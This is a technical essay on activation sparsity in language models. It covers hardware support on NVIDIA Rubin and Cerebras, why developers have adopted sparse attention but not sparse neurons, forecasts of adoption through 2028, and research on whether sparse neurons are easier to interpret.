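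Ultra's larger active share shows that developers don't simply minimise active parameters. It uses more of them per token than any other model in the table, but NVIDIA reports 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output. Part of the difference may come from software, since NVIDIA ran Ultra on its own serving program and the others on vLLM. Most of the rest probably comes from attention, because Ultra replaces most of its attention layers with layers that don't keep a growing cache. At these lengths, the weights in the feed-forward layers can't be the only major limit on throughput.

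### What closed developers have disclosed

Much less is known about the closed models that lead the field. Google has described its Gemini models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers since Gemini 1.5, but "sparse" here refers only to the choice of experts, not to the neurons inside them. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and has not described the architectures of its later flagship models. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture either, and the Gemma 4 report leaves the type and size of Claude Fable 5 blank.

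Open models from the same companies are only weak evidence about their closed models, because a company might hold back its best efficiency methods from open releases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, released in August 2025, uses a SwiGLU-type gate, and Google's Gemma models also keep a smooth gate. Elango and colleagues say that many leading proprietary models use experts, but they don't discuss activation sparsity in those models.

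A closed developer could have adopted activation sparsity without outsiders knowing. But it would face the same hardware limits as everyone else, and it would probably serve larger batches than most, which makes skipping neurons less attractive. Large closed services are more likely to use mixture-of-experts models, low-precision arithmetic and speculative decoding than activation sparsity.

### Sparse attention, which developers did adopt

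Several developers have adopted another kind of sparsity, sparse attention, in which each token reads only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest form is a sliding window. In the smaller Gemma 3n model, 24 of the 30 attention layers read only the latest 512 tokens, and the other six use full attention, reading all earlier tokens. After about 33,000 tokens, the 30 layers together read 4.7 times fewer cache entries than they would with full attention. Gemma 4 keeps this design, with five windowed layers for every full one in most of its models.

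DeepSeek uses a more selective form. In V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, a small scoring network ranks the earlier tokens for each new one, and the attention layer uses only the top 2,048. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the total, although the scoring network still processes them all. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model. Z.ai then adopted the same mechanism in GLM-5.

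NVIDIA has instead replaced most attention layers with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a fixed-size state. Only 4 of the 52 layers in Nemotron-H 8B are attention layers, and only 6 of the 62 in Nemotron Nano 2. This also reduces the computation needed for attention, though it isn't a form of sparsity.

Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Products now handle longer texts because models reason at length and work as agents, so attention accounts for a larger share of the total computation. The Ultra report gives long-running agents as the reason for the model's design.

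Sparse attention also remains useful in a batch, because each user has a separate cache. The 4.7-fold reduction in Gemma 3n is the same for 32 users as for one, if their texts are of that length. By contrast, with 95% of neurons inactive for each user, a batch of 32 users would still need about 87% of a gated layer's weights.

The reads and multiplications that remain are regular enough for a GPU to handle efficiently. A sliding window is one continuous stretch of the cache. DeepSeek's 2,048 tokens can be anywhere in the text, but all the attention heads in a layer use the same selection for a given token. Once the GPU has gathered those entries, it can multiply them by the queries of all the heads in one dense operation. Gathering the weights of active neurons is less efficient, because each gathered weight is used for only one token.

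Developers have adopted sparse attention and mostly ignored activation sparsity, probably because sparse attention reduces a growing cost at the batch sizes large services use, and skipping neurons mostly doesn't. The need to retrain and the risk of a new design don't explain the difference. DeepSeek added sparse attention by training an existing model further, as Lomeli and colleagues did with activation sparsity, and it reported little change in quality.

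## What could change developers' choice, and a forecast to the end of 2028

Large services gain little from skipping neurons, partly because their GPUs multiply dense blocks of numbers and can't take advantage of scattered zeros. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, partly removes that obstacle, and developers might reconsider for other reasons too. Most of these reasons favour moderate sparsity rather than the extreme kind that might make neurons readable.

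### Rubin skips two values in every four

Rubin supports 2:4 sparsity for activations. The chip divides a vector into groups of four neighbouring values, keeps two from each group and treats the other two as zero. If it keeps the two largest in magnitude, it keeps 1.76 and −0.54 from the earlier SiLU example (1.76, −0.54, −0.43 and 0.24). This regular pattern lets the chip multiply at twice the usual rate, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026).

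NVIDIA has offered the same pattern for weights for several chip generations, but hardly anyone used it because it required pruning and retraining the model. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools, removed support for it in 2026. The activation version is easier to adopt. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that most models need no changes and that operators can turn sparsity on with a flag, in feed-forward layers as well as attention. The detailed example in NVIDIA's own account of the chip covers only attention.

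Rubin's sparsity support saves little when applied to neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives Rubin's peak 4-bit speed as 50 quadrillion operations per second with sparsity and 35 quadrillion for training, which is also its dense speed, so sparsity makes the arithmetic at most 1.43 times faster. In a gated layer, only W2 takes neurons as its input, so skipping half of them speeds up only a third of the arithmetic and makes the layer at most 1.11 times faster. Applying the same pattern to the inputs of W1 and W3 raises that limit to 1.43 times, but it does so by dropping entries from the token's vector rather than by skipping idle neurons.

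The chip must also load all the weights, because each token keeps different values. Rubin reads 22 terabytes per second, so it needs about 1,590 operations per byte to be fully used, compared with 1,250 for the GB200. NVIDIA describes decoding as limited by memory. The feature should therefore help mainly with long prompts and very large batches.

Evidence on accuracy is mixed. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA showed benchmark results in which sparse models scored close to dense ones. Qin's tests, on earlier chips, compared adding 2:4 sparsity with moving to a lower precision, and lower precision did better whenever it was available. With 2:4 sparsity on the inputs of its linear layers and 8-bit numbers, Qwen3-8B scored 26 points lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than with a dense 4-bit format. On a Blackwell GPU, the sparse 8-bit version also took about 1.4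 times as long as NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. Adding bits reduces rounding error but doesn't restore the values that sparsity drops. For bell-shaped data, dropping two values in every four leaves an error of 36%, while rounding to 4 bits leaves 12%.

Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Cutting half of the matrix inputs fails Szatkowski and colleagues' 1% standard for Llama 3.1 8B but meets it for Gemma 3 27B if we ignore the pattern of the cuts.

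Qin also found that 2:4 sparsity becomes useful once developers can't lower precision any further, and they are getting close to that point. Rubin can use a lookup table to store weights in about 3 bits each, but it multiplies them in 8 bits, so a developer who already computes in 4 bits has no faster format to move to. This is the best reason to expect some services to turn on Rubin's sparsity.

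It is also a mild reason to prefer ReLU. If the zeros are independent, only about one group in 690 has more than two active neurons at Nemotron-H's 92.7% sparsity, so the pattern would discard almost nothing. But Rubin speeds up a layer with 50% zeros as much as one with 99%.

Ibarra and colleagues report that the next generation, Feynman, will have sparsity-aware data-movement instructions that avoid unnecessary loads and multiplications. These could increase the benefit of higher sparsity. But engineers will have to rewrite many of their GPU programs for Feynman, and developers will probably have designed most models released by the end of 2028 for earlier chips.

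### Cerebras has the better hardware for it

Cerebras's wafer-sized processor suits activation sparsity much better than a GPU does. Cerebras (2023) explains that its cores send each other individual numbers, filter out zeros before sending, and compute only when a nonzero number arrives. Scattered zeros therefore add almost no communication or computation, and the saving shouldn't depend on which neurons are active for other tokens in the batch.

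Arithmetic, rather than memory speed, also limits decoding on the wafer, even for a single user. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the wafer's balance point at 0.74 operations per byte, while decoding for one user needs about 2. Skipping arithmetic should therefore speed up decoding directly.

OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity between 2026 and 2028, which gives it a reason to design models for Cerebras's hardware. So far it doesn't seem to have used zero activations to save computation there. According to Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI runs on Cerebras chips, has the same architecture as GPT-OSS-120B and therefore a smooth gate. They also say that Cerebras's advertised 125 quadrillion operations per second assumes the chip can skip seven in eight of them, while developers get the dense rate of 15.6 quadrillion.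 In Cerebras's own worked example for large language models, the chip skips zero weights rather than zero activations.

The wafer is mainly short of memory capacity. It holds 44 gigabytes, and an idle neuron takes up as much of that as an active one. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the company's newest system keeps the same wafer and doubles its speed with more power and a higher clock frequency.

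### Small batches on devices and in fast modes

Skipping neurons saves the most on phones and laptops, yet Google seems to have dropped it from Gemma 4 while adopting low-precision weights and drafting. That decision is stronger evidence than the calculated savings, because Google could measure all three techniques on real phones.

Devices also have little influence on flagship models, because developers pay for data centres and not for users' computers. Sparsity would help enthusiasts who run very large models at home. ServeTheHome, for example, uses a Qwen3.5 model with nearly 400 billion parameters on a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory.

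Paid fast modes are a more promising source of small batches. Providers can speed up each user's output by putting fewer users in a batch, which also makes skipping neurons more worthwhile. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was meant to run 2.5 times faster, and Xie and colleagues say 80% of their company's AI spending in April 2026 went to it.

Exact zeros would suit this business well, because a provider could skip them in the fast mode and compute densely in the standard one, and both would give the same answers apart from rounding. But the measured gain is still modest. Park and colleagues found a gain of at most 1.2 times for a whole model, and drafting makes the effective batch larger again. Faster memory is also an alternative to sparsity here, since Rubin has 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth and providers get that without changing the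 model.

### Memory during training

*BitSparse* compresses the activations that a GPU stores during training without losing anything, by keeping one bit per neuron to mark whether it is active, followed by the values of the active neurons only. If a share s of the neurons is zero and each value has 16 bits, this takes about

16(1 − s) + 1 bits per neuron.

At Nemotron-H's 92.7% sparsity, that comes to 2.2 bits instead of 16. In tests on Nemotron-H, the memory needed for each additional token fell by 30%, and training steps took at most about 1% longer at practical text lengths. This benefit doesn't depend on how many users the model will later serve.

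Developers can already save this memory with checkpointing, in which the GPU discards activations and recomputes them when needed. *BitSparse* estimates that Nemotron-H needs 2,768 kilobytes per token with ordinary storage, 1,905 with compression and 1,759 with checkpointing of the feed-forward layers. Checkpointing made a test stack of feed-forward layers 17% slower, while compression provides most of the same saving with almost no slowdown.

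It is less clear how useful that is. When the researchers trained a small language model, compression let them process twice as many texts at once, but a training step took 7.42 seconds instead of 7.43. The 30% also excludes the memory for weights and the optimizer, which doesn't grow with the number of tokens. Storing activations in 8 bits reduces the compression at 90% sparsity from about 6.1-fold to 4.4-fold.

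The method doesn't yet work with gated layers, so a developer who wants it has to choose plain or squared ReLU before training starts. If someone adapts the method to gates, a developer could instead make a model sparse partway through training, as Lomeli and colleagues do, but the savings would start only after the switch.

Saving memory is a reason to make activations sparse, but not to make them much sparser than Nemotron-H's. The marker bit takes the same space however few neurons are active. By *BitSparse*'s figures, increasing Nemotron-H's sparsity from 92.7% to 99% would reduce its memory per token by less than 4%.

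### Whether developers will run out of experts

Developers would have more reason to adopt sparsity inside experts if they could no longer save compute by adding experts and running a smaller share of them. Park and colleagues argue that saving compute this way is getting harder. Besides the problem of idle experts, a model's experts may learn similar things, and each expert gets fewer training updates as the number of experts grows.

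There is little sign yet of a limit on how small a share of its experts a model can use for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 8 of 128 (6.3%), and its later Qwen3.5 397B uses 10 of 512 (2%). NVIDIA is also reducing the overhead of running many experts. On Rubin, a program can switch to a different expert's weights by giving the new address in the load instruction, whereas on Blackwell it had to rewrite a record in memory each time.

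Even if routing stalled, developers wouldn't need exact zeros to save computation inside experts. They could skip small values in an ordinary SwiGLU model, as Park and colleagues did.

### Cheaper engineering

Sparse computation needs unusual GPU programs, called kernels, which used to take specialists a long time to write. AI systems now do much of that work. *BitSparse*, a paper by four researchers, used AI tools to optimise its kernels, with a simple automated-research prompt and some human direction. The kernels ran more than seven times as fast as a plain PyTorch version and, in the best case, reached 97% of the attainable memory speed.

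Better kernels do matter. Qin found that NVIDIA's standard routine for pruning and compressing activations was several times slower than a specially written kernel, slow enough to cancel most of the gain from sparsity. Cetin and colleagues needed a new data format before their sparse models ran faster than dense ones.

AI tools probably matter most because they make sparsity easier to try. But no kernel can avoid loading a weight that some token in the batch needs, and that is the main problem in a large service. AI tools also make rival methods easier to develop, including lower-precision formats and better routing.

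### Probabilities for flagship models

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of how many flagship models will use activation sparsity. Park and colleagues expect sparsity inside experts to become more useful as models grow, and Xie and colleagues expect developers to design some models around Cerebras's wafer, but neither group gives a probability.

The probabilities below are the author's judgement. A flagship is a leading developer's most capable general model at its release. An outcome counts only if published weights, code or documents confirm it, since closed developers reveal little. The first outcome excludes NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models already appear to meet it.

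| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A leading developer other than NVIDIA releases a flagship in which most feed-forward neurons are exactly zero for a typical token | 35% |
| A major service uses Rubin's 2:4 pattern by default on a flagship's feed-forward neurons | 20% |
| A major service skips a flagship's inactive neurons by default in some other way | 7% |
| A flagship has fewer than 100 active neurons per layer for an average token, in at least half its layers | 2% |
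| Most flagships with a published architecture are mixture-of-experts models | 95% |
| Most of those flagships have an official version with weights of about 4 bits or fewer | 90% |

**Exact zeros.** The five other developers in the earlier table of leading open models have all kept a smooth gate, as far as anyone can tell. Laplace's rule, which adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record, gives each of them a one in seven chance of switching over a similar period. The chance that at least one switches would be 54% if they decided independently, but they copy one another's designs and share the same reasons for keeping SwiGLU. The rule also tends to overestimate the chance of things that have never happened. These two considerations lower the estimate to about 25%, and the savings in training memory and the good fit with Rubin raise it to 35%.

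A DeepSeek or Qwen flagship model whose configuration file specifies squared ReLU would settle the question. A published test showing that squared ReLU matches SwiGLU in a mixture-of-experts model with over 100 billion parameters would raise the estimate to about 50%. If NVIDIA's next Nemotron went back to a smooth gate, the estimate should fall to about 20%.

**Skipping neurons.** Almost no one used 2:4 sparsity for weights despite several generations of hardware support, which is a discouraging precedent. But 2:4 sparsity for activations is much easier to try, and developers are running out of lower-precision formats. Still, CoreWeave's early Rubin benchmarks used 4-bit numbers, drafting and experts spread over many GPUs, but apparently not activation sparsity. Services may also turn on activation sparsity only for attention, where long texts make the saving larger.

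If vLLM enabled the pattern by default for feed-forward layers, the estimate should rise to about 60%. Independent tests on long reasoning tasks would also be informative, more so than measures of prediction error, because when Qin retrained models with sparse weights, perplexity kept improving long after GSM8K scores had stalled. If the large serving libraries still don't support the pattern for feed-forward layers by the end of 2027, an estimate of 5% would be more reasonable.

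Other ways of skipping neurons get only a 7% chance because they help mainly with small batches. The signs to watch for are a serving library that skips exact zeros by default and a Cerebras speed record set with a model that has a ReLU-type activation function.

**A sparse basis.** The threshold is a number of neurons because percentages mislead in mixture-of-experts models. Nemotron 3 Super may use well under 1% of all its feed-forward neurons for a token, but that is still about 4,700 per layer. T5-Base used about 83, so passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee readable neurons.

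Rubin gives no extra speed beyond 50% sparsity, and training memory use falls little beyond 93%. Extreme sparsity would be useful for large batches and on Cerebras's wafer, but the largest model that Cetin and colleagues trained to this level has 2 billion parameters. The estimate would rise to about 10% if a mixture-of-experts model with over 100 billion parameters reached extreme sparsity with little loss on long tasks, or if there were evidence that Feynman runs faster with each further increase in sparsity.

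**Experts and low precision.** Every leading open flagship outside Google's Gemma family already uses experts, and NVIDIA lists support for its 4-bit format in TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and SGLang, three of the main serving programs. Rubin's hardware improves both methods. The forecast for experts would fall to about 80% if two leading developers released dense flagships. The forecast for low precision would fall to about 70% if developers went back to 8-bit weights because rounding errors were building up over long agent tasks.

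## What sparse activations do for the readability of neurons

Small models with fewer than 100 active neurons per layer exist, and their neurons are much easier to read than those of ordinary models. A flagship model that sparse is unlikely before 2029. Developers are more likely to adopt moderate sparsity, and hardly anyone has measured how that affects readability.

### The Sparse Transformer

The best controlled evidence comes from the Sparse Transformer, which Korznikov and colleagues built for testing interpretability methods on a model whose units researchers already understand. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each model has five layers and represents a token as a vector of 256 numbers. The feed-forward layers have no gate and contain between 256 and 16,384 neurons. In 28 of the models, a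 top-k rule keeps only the 8, 16, 32 or 64 largest values after ReLU. The other seven have no limit and serve as dense baselines.

A strict top-k rule can waste neurons, because a neuron that never ranks among the top k gets no training signal. Korznikov and colleagues therefore gave new random weights, every 1,000 steps, to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. With eight active neurons, 3.5% of neurons were still dead at the end of training in layers of 8,192 neurons, and 22.9% in layers of 16,384. They used the model with 8,192 neurons per layer for their interpretability tests.

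### How readable its neurons are

Language models have too many neurons for people to interpret one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and scored the explanations automatically. Korznikov and colleagues use a later version of this idea on 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the passages that activate a neuron most and describes what they have in common. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't, with ten of each. The score is the share of passages it sorts correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

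| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

GPT-4o-mini sorted about 17 of 20 passages correctly for the sparse model and 12 for the dense model with the same prediction error. Extra width alone helps a little (the widest of these dense models reached 13), but most of the gain comes from the top-k rule.

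Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to verbs such as "plan" and "brainstorm", another to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

The gap between sparse and dense models might be smaller with a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, which is now a weak model. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues reports that scores rise with the ability of the model that writes the explanations, so a stronger model might find patterns in dense neurons that GPT-4o-mini missed. The test may also favour neurons that seldom fire. The average neuron in the sparse model fires on about one token in a thousand, and even a neuron with random weights might be easy to describe if only a few words activated it. Scoring an untrained model with the same top-k rule would show how large this effect is.

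The descriptions also fit strong activations better than weak ones. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "she saw something strange -". At a tenth of that strength, it fires on words such as "that", "it" and "in", sometimes in sentences where nothing surprising happens. The automated score gives such cases little weight, because a passage's chance of being one of the ten active passages used is proportional to how strongly the neuron fires on it.

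### Predictions that depend on a dozen neurons

A readable neuron is more useful if researchers can see how it contributes to what the model does. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning small sets of neurons that together produce a particular prediction. After the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. They ranked the neurons by how much each one affected that probability and added them to the circuit step by step, running two tests at each step. The probability should stay close to 98% when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, and it should fall sharply when only the circuit's neurons are set to zero.

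Eleven neurons were enough to keep 96% of the original probability of "eat", and removing those eleven cut it to about a fifth. The circuit is easy to follow. Neurons in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to", others in the first two layers fire when a named character is hungry, and neurons in the last three layers raise the probability of "eat". When the researchers forced a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

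They repeated this for 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the original probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons, and sizes ranged from 3 to 49. For comparison, the model can activate at most 40 neurons per token across its five layers, or about 400 over a ten-token prompt.

Some of the smallest circuits are only part of what produces the model's prediction. Three neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction that a girl who has brushed her hair looks in the "mirror". But when those three are set to zero and the rest of the model runs normally, the prediction keeps 90% of its probability, so other neurons evidently support it too. With 20 neurons per circuit, removing the circuit cut the probability to a fifth or less in 11 of the 16 cases.

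All the prompts have an easy answer, to which the full model gives a probability of at least 80%. Korznikov and colleagues also give no circuit sizes for the dense baselines, so it's hard to tell how much of the circuits' simplicity comes from sparsity and how much from the simplicity of children's stories.

### What readability costs in width

Making fewer neurons active raises the prediction error, and making the layer wider lowers it. Across their 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fit this trade-off with

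loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 and K is the number that stay active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel that, the layer has to become 8^(0.015/0.038) times wider, which is about 2.3 times. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a path to larger interpretable models, because mixture-of-experts models already expand their layers by 8 to 64 times without a matching increase in computation.

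The comparison with a dense model is less favourable. The sparse model needs 8,192 neurons to match the prediction error of a dense model with 1,024. For each token, the dense layer uses 1,024 rows of W1 and 1,024 columns of W2. The sparse layer uses only 8 columns of W2, but it has to compute all 8,192 rows of W1 to find out which neurons rank highest. That makes 8,200 rows and columns instead of 2,048, or four times as many operations, even if the software skips the W2 column of every inactive neuron.

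The same calculation can compare sparse models with each other. By the formula, a layer with 64 active neurons out of about 3,600 would perform as well as the readable one while using less than half as many operations. A developer who wanted only efficiency would therefore choose the less sparse model in this design.

A way of choosing neurons that takes less compute would change that, and Schug has built one. The gate computes two short lists of scores and rates each neuron by combining one score from each list. To choose among a million neurons, it computes 2,000 scores instead of a million. The layer then multiplies only by the weights of the chosen neurons, so it does not use most of its input or output weights. In the largest models, each token uses under 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters.

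At every training compute budget tested, Schug's models had lower perplexity than dense models. Surprisingly, they worked best without an activation function on the chosen neurons. Adding ReLU raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1.

This is the best evidence that a model can be both extremely sparse and efficient, but it is early. The largest budget was 6 × 10^18 operations, which is tiny by frontier standards. Schug compared models using the same number of operations and warns that the results don't translate directly into training time on current hardware. The earlier experiments showed that GPUs are bad at fetching scattered neurons.

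Schug's interpretability results concern sets of neurons rather than single ones. In a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, the set the gate chose for "dog" resembled the sets for other animals, and the set for the name "Max" resembled those for other names. But for "wore", the most similar sets came from words with no apparent relation. Schug also ran prompts such as "The turtle was" with the neurons chosen for a different noun, which moved the prediction only moderately toward that noun's adjective. Nobody has yet scored the individual neurons, so we don't know whether they would score as well as those in the Sparse Transformer.

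### The gap between efficient and readable sparsity

Models that developers trained for efficiency have far more active neurons than the one that Korznikov and colleagues trained to be readable:

| Model | Active neurons per layer | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8 of 8,192 | 0.1% |
| Largest model by Cetin and colleagues | 24 of 5,632 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3n, sparse layers only | 410 of 8,192 | 5% |
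| Nemotron-H 8B | 1,560 of 21,504 | 7% |
| Spark Transformer | 1,106 of 13,824 | 8% |
| Largest model by Lomeli and colleagues | 1,600 of 14,200 | 11% |

Gemma 3n keeps about 50 times as large a share of its neurons active as the Sparse Transformer does, and Spark Transformer about 80 times. To see everything that the Sparse Transformer's feed-forward layers did for one token, a researcher would look up 40 neurons. In Gemma 3n, a single sparse layer has ten times that many active neurons, and two thirds of the layers have no sparsity setting.

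The real gap may be somewhat smaller than the difference between these numbers. A model trained on children's stories has few concepts to represent, so eight active neurons per layer may be enough. A frontier model that handles law and programming in many languages probably needs more active neurons per token, even if each one has a single meaning. A readable frontier model might therefore have dozens or hundreds of active neurons in a layer, though these could still be a very small share of the total if the layer is wide enough.

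The most informative model to examine is the one Cetin and colleagues trained on ordinary text for speed. Its share came within a factor of about four of the Sparse Transformer's. If its neurons are readable, then training for efficiency alone produced something close to a sparse basis. But the model has only 2 billion parameters, and its sparsity came with a loss in quality that a smaller dense model might have avoided.

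### Whether moderate sparsity helps

Korznikov and colleagues reported readability scores only for the model with eight active neurons and for the dense baselines, so their results don't show how quickly readability falls as more neurons become active. They also trained and released models with 16, 32 and 64 active neurons. Nobody seems to have published such scores for models converted to ReLU or trained with a sparsity penalty either.

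The dense baselines use ReLU, so they are dense only in the sense that no rule limits how many neurons fire. ReLU models usually have many zero activations anyway, such as the 84% that Cetin and colleagues got without a penalty. If the baselines were similar, about 80% or 90% of their activations were zero, yet they scored only 0.57 to 0.67, which is not much better than guessing.

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) is the closest direct test at moderate sparsity, but it puts the zeros in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to, instead of in the neurons. Its top-k rule keeps 64 of the vector's 1,024 or 2,048 entries and sets the rest to zero. That leaves 6% or 3% of entries active, close to the levels in Gemma 3n and Spark Transformer. The last two layers stay dense.

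Token entropy measures how evenly an entry's activity spreads over the vocabulary, so lower entropy means a more selective entry. It was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers and mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the ordinary model, apart from a dip in the middle layers. If these figures use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to responding evenly to between 400 and 1,100 tokens in the sparse layers and between 3,000 and 13,000 in the ordinary model. Moderate sparsity therefore made the entries several times more selective, but several hundred tokens is still a lot for one concept.

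Part of the fall in entropy is also automatic, because an entry that is zero for 95% of tokens spreads its activity over fewer tokens, whether or not those tokens have anything in common. Takahashi and colleagues address this by also measuring whether the tokens that activate an entry are similar in meaning, and the sparse models did better on that measure too.

They also picked a few of the most selective entries and amplified them while the model wrote a story. Amplifying an entry for "work" produced a story about a power plant and its engines. Amplifying one for numbers produced a stream of number words that hardly formed sentences. These examples show that some entries have a recognisable effect, but they are weak evidence of what a typical entry does.

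Performance fell sharply. In the largest model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, which is worse than the 11.22 of an ordinary model with the same vector length and a third of the layers. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give about 25%. Takahashi and colleagues call the rise in perplexity modest, but no developer would accept it. Sparse feed-forward layers reduce performance much less at similar levels of sparsity, so these results are stronger evidence about the residual stream than about neurons.

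OpenAI's summary also mentions that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores, and the credits in the paper by Bills and colleagues show that one of these functions was sparse. Neither source gives enough detail to tell how sparse it was or how much it helped.

This suggests that moderate sparsity makes neurons somewhat more selective but leaves their scores far below the Sparse Transformer's. Gemma 3n would be a good model for testing whether 95% sparsity makes neurons readable. Google made its first ten layers that sparse, and according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the first quarter of an ordinary model's layers has substantially more superposition than the rest. Any effect should therefore be easiest to see in those layers. A researcher could compare their neurons' scores with those of neurons at the same depth in a dense Gemma model,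 without training anything.

### How features can hide

An earlier attempt to design readable neurons shows how a model can appear more readable than it is. The activation function that Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Softmax Linear Units*, called SoLU, multiplies each value by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x_i) = x_i × e^(x_i) / (sum of e^(x_j) over all neurons)

The activation function makes large values suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). The suppressed values are small rather than exactly zero, but the function still encourages a model to represent a feature with one neuron instead of spreading it over many.

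SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that when they added a LayerNorm after SoLU, models from 1 to 64 layers performed about as well as ordinary ones. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

Elhage and colleagues then compared 300 neurons from SoLU models with 300 from ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. They don't know why, but larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are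 harder to recognise in two minutes.

The LayerNorm that restored performance also seems to have brought back features spread over several neurons. Suppose one such feature activates two of four neurons, producing (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), while a stronger signal of (4, 4, 0, 0) becomes about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). LayerNorm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). The rest of the model therefore receives the same signal in both cases, but someone who looks at the neurons before LayerNorm sees very little activity in the first case.

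Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples and found that after LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded. The team later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability, because a neuron that has one meaning when it fires strongly may have several when it fires weakly.

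A top-k rule avoids this problem because rescaling cannot recover an exact zero. But the neurons that remain active can still carry weak signals with other meanings. The neuron that fires before surprises may be an example. A test that samples weak and strong activations equally would help settle whether this happens in the Sparse Transformer.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), also from Anthropic, describes models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in such a layer, because a feature can't be a combination of neurons if only one fires, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

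They explain this with a small example. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it.

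Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't produce fully monosemantic language models, and they turned to sparse autoencoders instead. But their example depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the model could reach zero loss without combining features. The Sparse Transformer has 8,192 neurons per layer for a very narrow kind of text, which may be why it does so much better than the earlier experiments would suggest. Its score of 0.866 is also compatible with some neurons having more than one meaning.

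The main question is therefore how many neurons a model of ordinary text would need. Bricken and colleagues analysed a layer of 512 neurons using sparse autoencoders with up to 131,072 units, 256 times as many. The researchers chose the number of units, so it doesn't measure how many features the layer had, but it suggests that widening a layer 2.3 times, or even 8 times, may fall well short for a model trained on more than children's stories.

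### Ordinary neurons already give short circuits

The case for a new architecture also depends on how well researchers can read existing models. Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University needed only about 200 ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to account for its choice between singular and plural verbs.

The researchers used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take the verbs "are" and "is". For each neuron, they measured how much its activation changed between the two and multiplied this by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the choice of verb. They then checked whether the model still chose correctly when only the highest-ranked neurons could vary.

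Two changes in method made such a small circuit possible. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the layer's output, after multiplication by W2, as neurons. Using the actual neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

The 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the model's total, and the 12 in the median Sparse Transformer circuit are about 0.03% of that model's. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one circuit covers many sentences of a few fixed types and the other covers a single prompt.

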